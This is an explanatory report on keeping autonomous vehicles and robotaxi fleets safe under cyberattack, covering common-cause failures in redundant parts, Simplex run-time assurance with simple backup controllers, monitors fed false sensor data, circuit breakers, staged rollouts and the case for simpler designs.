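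The simulated car completed 85% of its trips without an attack, 68% when an attacker altered its steering and acceleration commands, and 80% when an attacker added a false obstacle to its LiDAR data. The false obstacle makes a collision seem close, which is one of RAIL's signs of danger, so an attacker can trigger this system too. RAIL also lets a person take over, so it does not remove the need for people.

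### Why a second copy helps less than expected

*Redundancy* means having more than one component for the same job. Suppose a car has two braking channels, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a power cut. If q is the chance that a channel fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

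βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 1 in a million, so the pair is about 51 times as likely to fail as the simple calculation suggests. The table compares ways to improve the pair, assuming a common cause disables every channel.

| Design | Total failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| Two channels, 5% common causes | 51 |
| Three channels, 5% common causes | 50 |
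| Two channels, each half as likely to fail, 5% common causes | 25 |
| Two channels, 1% common causes | 11 |

A third copy is almost useless here, while separating the two existing channels more thoroughly removes most of the risk.

Nuclear power stations have some of the best records of common-cause failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that when one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the other fails with it about 1% of the time. When the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris, the figure is about 3.5%. Recorded common-cause failures fell from 33 a year around the turn of the century to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for safety but makes the rates harder to estimate. Researchers are still trying to find out whether the records for digital control systems allow an estimate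 at all.

Pump rates are a poor guide to software, because two identical programs contain the same bugs. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that such bugs are the main common-cause concern, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this to machine learning and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, also recommends separate signal paths and power sources. For example, although a camera and a LiDAR measure different things, a car can lose both at once if they share a power supply.

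β describes how often backups fail together by chance, so the calculation is less useful when there is an attacker. In the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power distribution, for example, the intruders cut the power by remote control and had also arranged for backup power supplies in control centres to switch off. They flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Crews then drove to the substations and restored the power by hand within hours. A network with no crews would have needed a backup that the intruders could not reach from a computer.

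### Carrying on with less

A system that still has some working equipment may not need to stop. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) summarises discussions among 30 experts, who agreed that stopping is not always the safest way to fail. Robotaxi fleets have since given larger examples of this.

To keep operating, the system has to know which of its sensors to ignore. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes that the machine make a movement for which compromised and uncompromised sensors should give clearly different results. It then updates its estimate of how likely each sensor is to be compromised, and switches off only those it identifies as compromised. For example, if an attacker has added a fixed error to a drone's position readings, a deliberate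 turn may expose a mismatch that straight flight would hide. The manoeuvre needs free space, which a car in a narrow lane may not have.

Another approach is to correct the bad data. *SpecGuard* (2024), a recovery system for robotic vehicles, reconstructs the vehicle's position and orientation during an attack. Its squared error was about a third of that of methods that combine several sensors or filter out the disturbance.

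The system also has to judge how long it can safely continue, which depends on which part it has lost. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give an example that fits a car with one main positioning unit and two weaker units that work only as a pair. If all three fail at random and at the same rate, losing one of the weaker units leaves 86% of the original expected time to complete failure, while losing the main unit leaves 43%. A rule that only counted failed parts would treat the two cases alike. An attacker who has disabled the main unit may already be working on the others, so even 43% could be too optimistic.

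### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers cannot test a neural network in every situation it will encounter, but *run-time assurance* lets them use it despite this. In its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the machine. When a monitor detects that an unsafe state is near, it switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what the complex controller may do, without proving that it always behaves well.

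A similar idea works in fighter aircraft, where the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. Auto GCAS automatically pulls up an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These were impending accidents rather than attacks, and the pilot was there to take over again once the aircraft was safe.

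*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the architecture on a small wheeled rover. The rover's computer had two isolated parts. One ran a neural network and had internet access. The other, which had no internet access, read the LiDAR and controlled the motors. As the rover approached an obstacle, this protected part limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it.

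When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the rover triggered a stop within 100 ms of detecting it. In a simulated attack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover swerved more but still finished the 20-metre course without a collision, because the protected part reduced its speed near the walls. They acknowledge that this test may not count as a proper cyberattack. A real intruder would probably also try to break out of the unprotected part.

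The software that separates the two parts can also shut down an infected part and restore a clean copy. The researchers describe this repair but did not test it. Restoring the copy would remove the intruder but not the flaw that let it in, so the same attack could succeed again right away.

The rover also needs an operator to approve the return to the neural network after a stop. A driverless car would need a rule for resuming by itself, and an attacker could trigger another stop each time it resumed.

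The simple controller can also be restrictive. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller may act freely only in states from which engineers have proved that the simple one can recover. If they can prove this for only a small set of states, the machine will often switch to the simple controller unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues use several simple controllers to enlarge that set.

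Most monitors also check only for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the machine can still finish its task, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). A drone could avoid every tree and still run out of battery before reaching a landing site.

### When the attacker feeds the monitor

A monitor can act only on the data it receives. The rover's monitor uses only LiDAR, so the interference that shut down commercial LiDARs in other tests could leave it with no data. If the monitor lets the rover keep moving without data (fail-open), the rover would be unprotected. If it stops the rover instead (fail-closed), anyone with the right transmitter could bring the rover to a halt.

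False data is harder to handle. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and one reads 20 metres and the other 60. If one of them may be false, a program can't tell from these readings alone which is correct. With a third sensor, it can. In general, a system needs at least 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to tolerate q false ones.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for a monitor with noise-free measurements. The monitor can guarantee safety against q false measurements only if the remaining measurements would still show whether the system is safe after any 2q were removed. When this condition fails, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe situation produce identical readings. Any monitor that relies on those readings must then either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger, however much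 computing power it has.

Al-Eryani studied mobile networks, where an attacker can own some of the phones that supply the measurements. With three counters that outsiders could not influence, the monitor in the example network could tolerate six false measurements instead of two. A car designer may therefore gain more from a few well-protected sensors than from many exposed ones.

An attacker can force the switch by creating real danger, even if the monitor is perfect. In a mobile network, the attacker's phones can cause congestion and report it truthfully. On a road, two drivers could box in a driverless car until its simple controller took over. Every message and measurement would be correct, so neither encryption nor a plausibility check would help.

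Monitors can do better if they test their data actively. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes a robot that adds a small hidden signal to its own movements and checks whether it appears in the camera images, because recorded images do not contain the current signal. When researchers replayed old images to the robot, it came within 3 cm of a human arm in 20 of 30 runs. With a monitor that stopped it when the signal was missing, it never came that close. In 2 of the 30 runs, the monitor stopped the robot before the attack had begun. Unnecessary stops like these are more dangerous on a motorway than in a laboratory.

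### Slowing a cascade

Software engineers use several methods to slow a cascading failure.

A *circuit breaker* is a program that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,500 requests data from a map service once a second. After five failures in a row, the car's breaker opens and blocks requests for a minute. It then lets one through as a test and closes if the test succeeds. During an outage, the fleet sends about 25 requests a second instead of 1,500, so the service has a better chance to recover. The cars should test at random times, or all 1,500 requests may arrive together.

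An attacker can use the breaker to make a jammer more efficient. Blocking five requests opens the breaker, and the attacker then only has to block one test request a minute. The car loses the service completely, although the jammer is on less than 2% of the time. Sending several test requests at unpredictable moments makes the attack harder but puts more load on a service that really is failing.

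*Rate limits* cap how often something may happen. They usually apply to requests, but a company could also limit its own defences, as Amazon decided to do after its outage. If automatic responses could stop at most 30 cars every ten minutes, a false alarm across the fleet would take more than eight hours to stop all 1,500, which would give staff time to notice. But if the alarm was genuine, most of the cars would keep driving with a dangerous flaw, so the limit should probably not apply to a car in immediate danger.

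A limit on incoming requests has a different weakness. If all senders share it, an attacker can use it up and shut out everyone else. If each sender has a separate limit, the attacker can get around it by creating more sender identities.

In a *staged rollout*, a company sends an update to a few machines first and waits before sending it to the rest. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had not released that kind of update in stages, and after the crash it promised to do so.

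Small stages catch only common faults. If an update disables one car in 200 each day, a one-day trial on 15 cars has a 7% chance of revealing the problem, and a trial on 150 cars has a 53% chance. Someone who plants malicious code in an update can set the code to stay inactive until every car has installed the update. When the update is a security patch, the last cars to receive it stay vulnerable longest, possibly after attackers have worked out from the patch what it fixes.

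### Local decisions and central ones

A car can act within milliseconds and without a connection, but it receives only its own alarms. If one car's braking computer reports an intrusion, the cause may be a loose wire. If 200 cars report the same intrusion within an hour, an attack or a bad update is far more likely, and only a central system can detect that pattern. The fleet also needs a central system to limit how many cars stop at once, but an intruder who controls that system can send a harmful command to every car.

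Vehicles therefore need both on-board and central defences. A reasonable division is for the car to contain an attack, for example by isolating a component and slowing down, while the centre looks for the cause and supplies a permanent fix. The car should also limit what the centre can make it do, so that a forged order to stop at once on a motorway has no effect.

The same choice arises inside the car. The REACT researchers consider running their program on one central computer, on one for each section of the car, or on every component. A central copy can monitor the whole car, but if it fails, the car loses all its responses. Separate copies avoid this but need a secure way to coordinate. Otherwise, one might restart the camera while another was switching to it as a backup, much as Amazon's automated systems undid one another's work.

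### The case for fewer connections

Nearly every defence so far adds software. In their 2025 survey, Hamad and colleagues doubt that this is the right direction and argue for simpler designs instead of increasingly complex systems and protection. Leaving out unnecessary features gives attackers fewer ways in. It also makes it easier for engineers to understand how someone could misuse what remains, and sometimes to prove that it is secure.

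Hamad and colleagues' main example is the Volkswagen leak. A debugging tool on a server run by CARIAD, the group's software company, let anyone who found the right web address download a copy of the program's memory. The copy contained keys to other cloud services, which the investigators used to reach 9.5 terabytes of vehicle data, including months of location history. CARIAD had given its developers security training, and Hamad and colleagues see no sign that it was more careless than other companies. More training might not have prevented the leak, but removing the debugging tool would have closed this route, and deleting old location data would have reduced the harm.

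One leak is not enough evidence that simpler systems are safer in general, and this one exposed data without affecting how any car drove. The argument also conflicts with the case for diverse backups, since two different braking systems are harder to understand than one. Thieme and colleagues report a possible compromise from earlier workshops, dividing a complex system into compartments, but add that the boundaries are difficult to choose.

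The Simplex architecture follows this approach by limiting the size of the part that must not fail, though that part may not stay small in practice. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the rover's computer made the design considerably more complicated. Even the protected part ran Linux and a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

A robotaxi company can remove debugging tools before release, delete old location data and keep the entertainment system off the network that carries braking commands. It should be more careful about removing the cars' mobile connection. Attackers could no longer jam the connection or break in through it, but a technician would have to visit all 1,500 cars to install an urgent patch.
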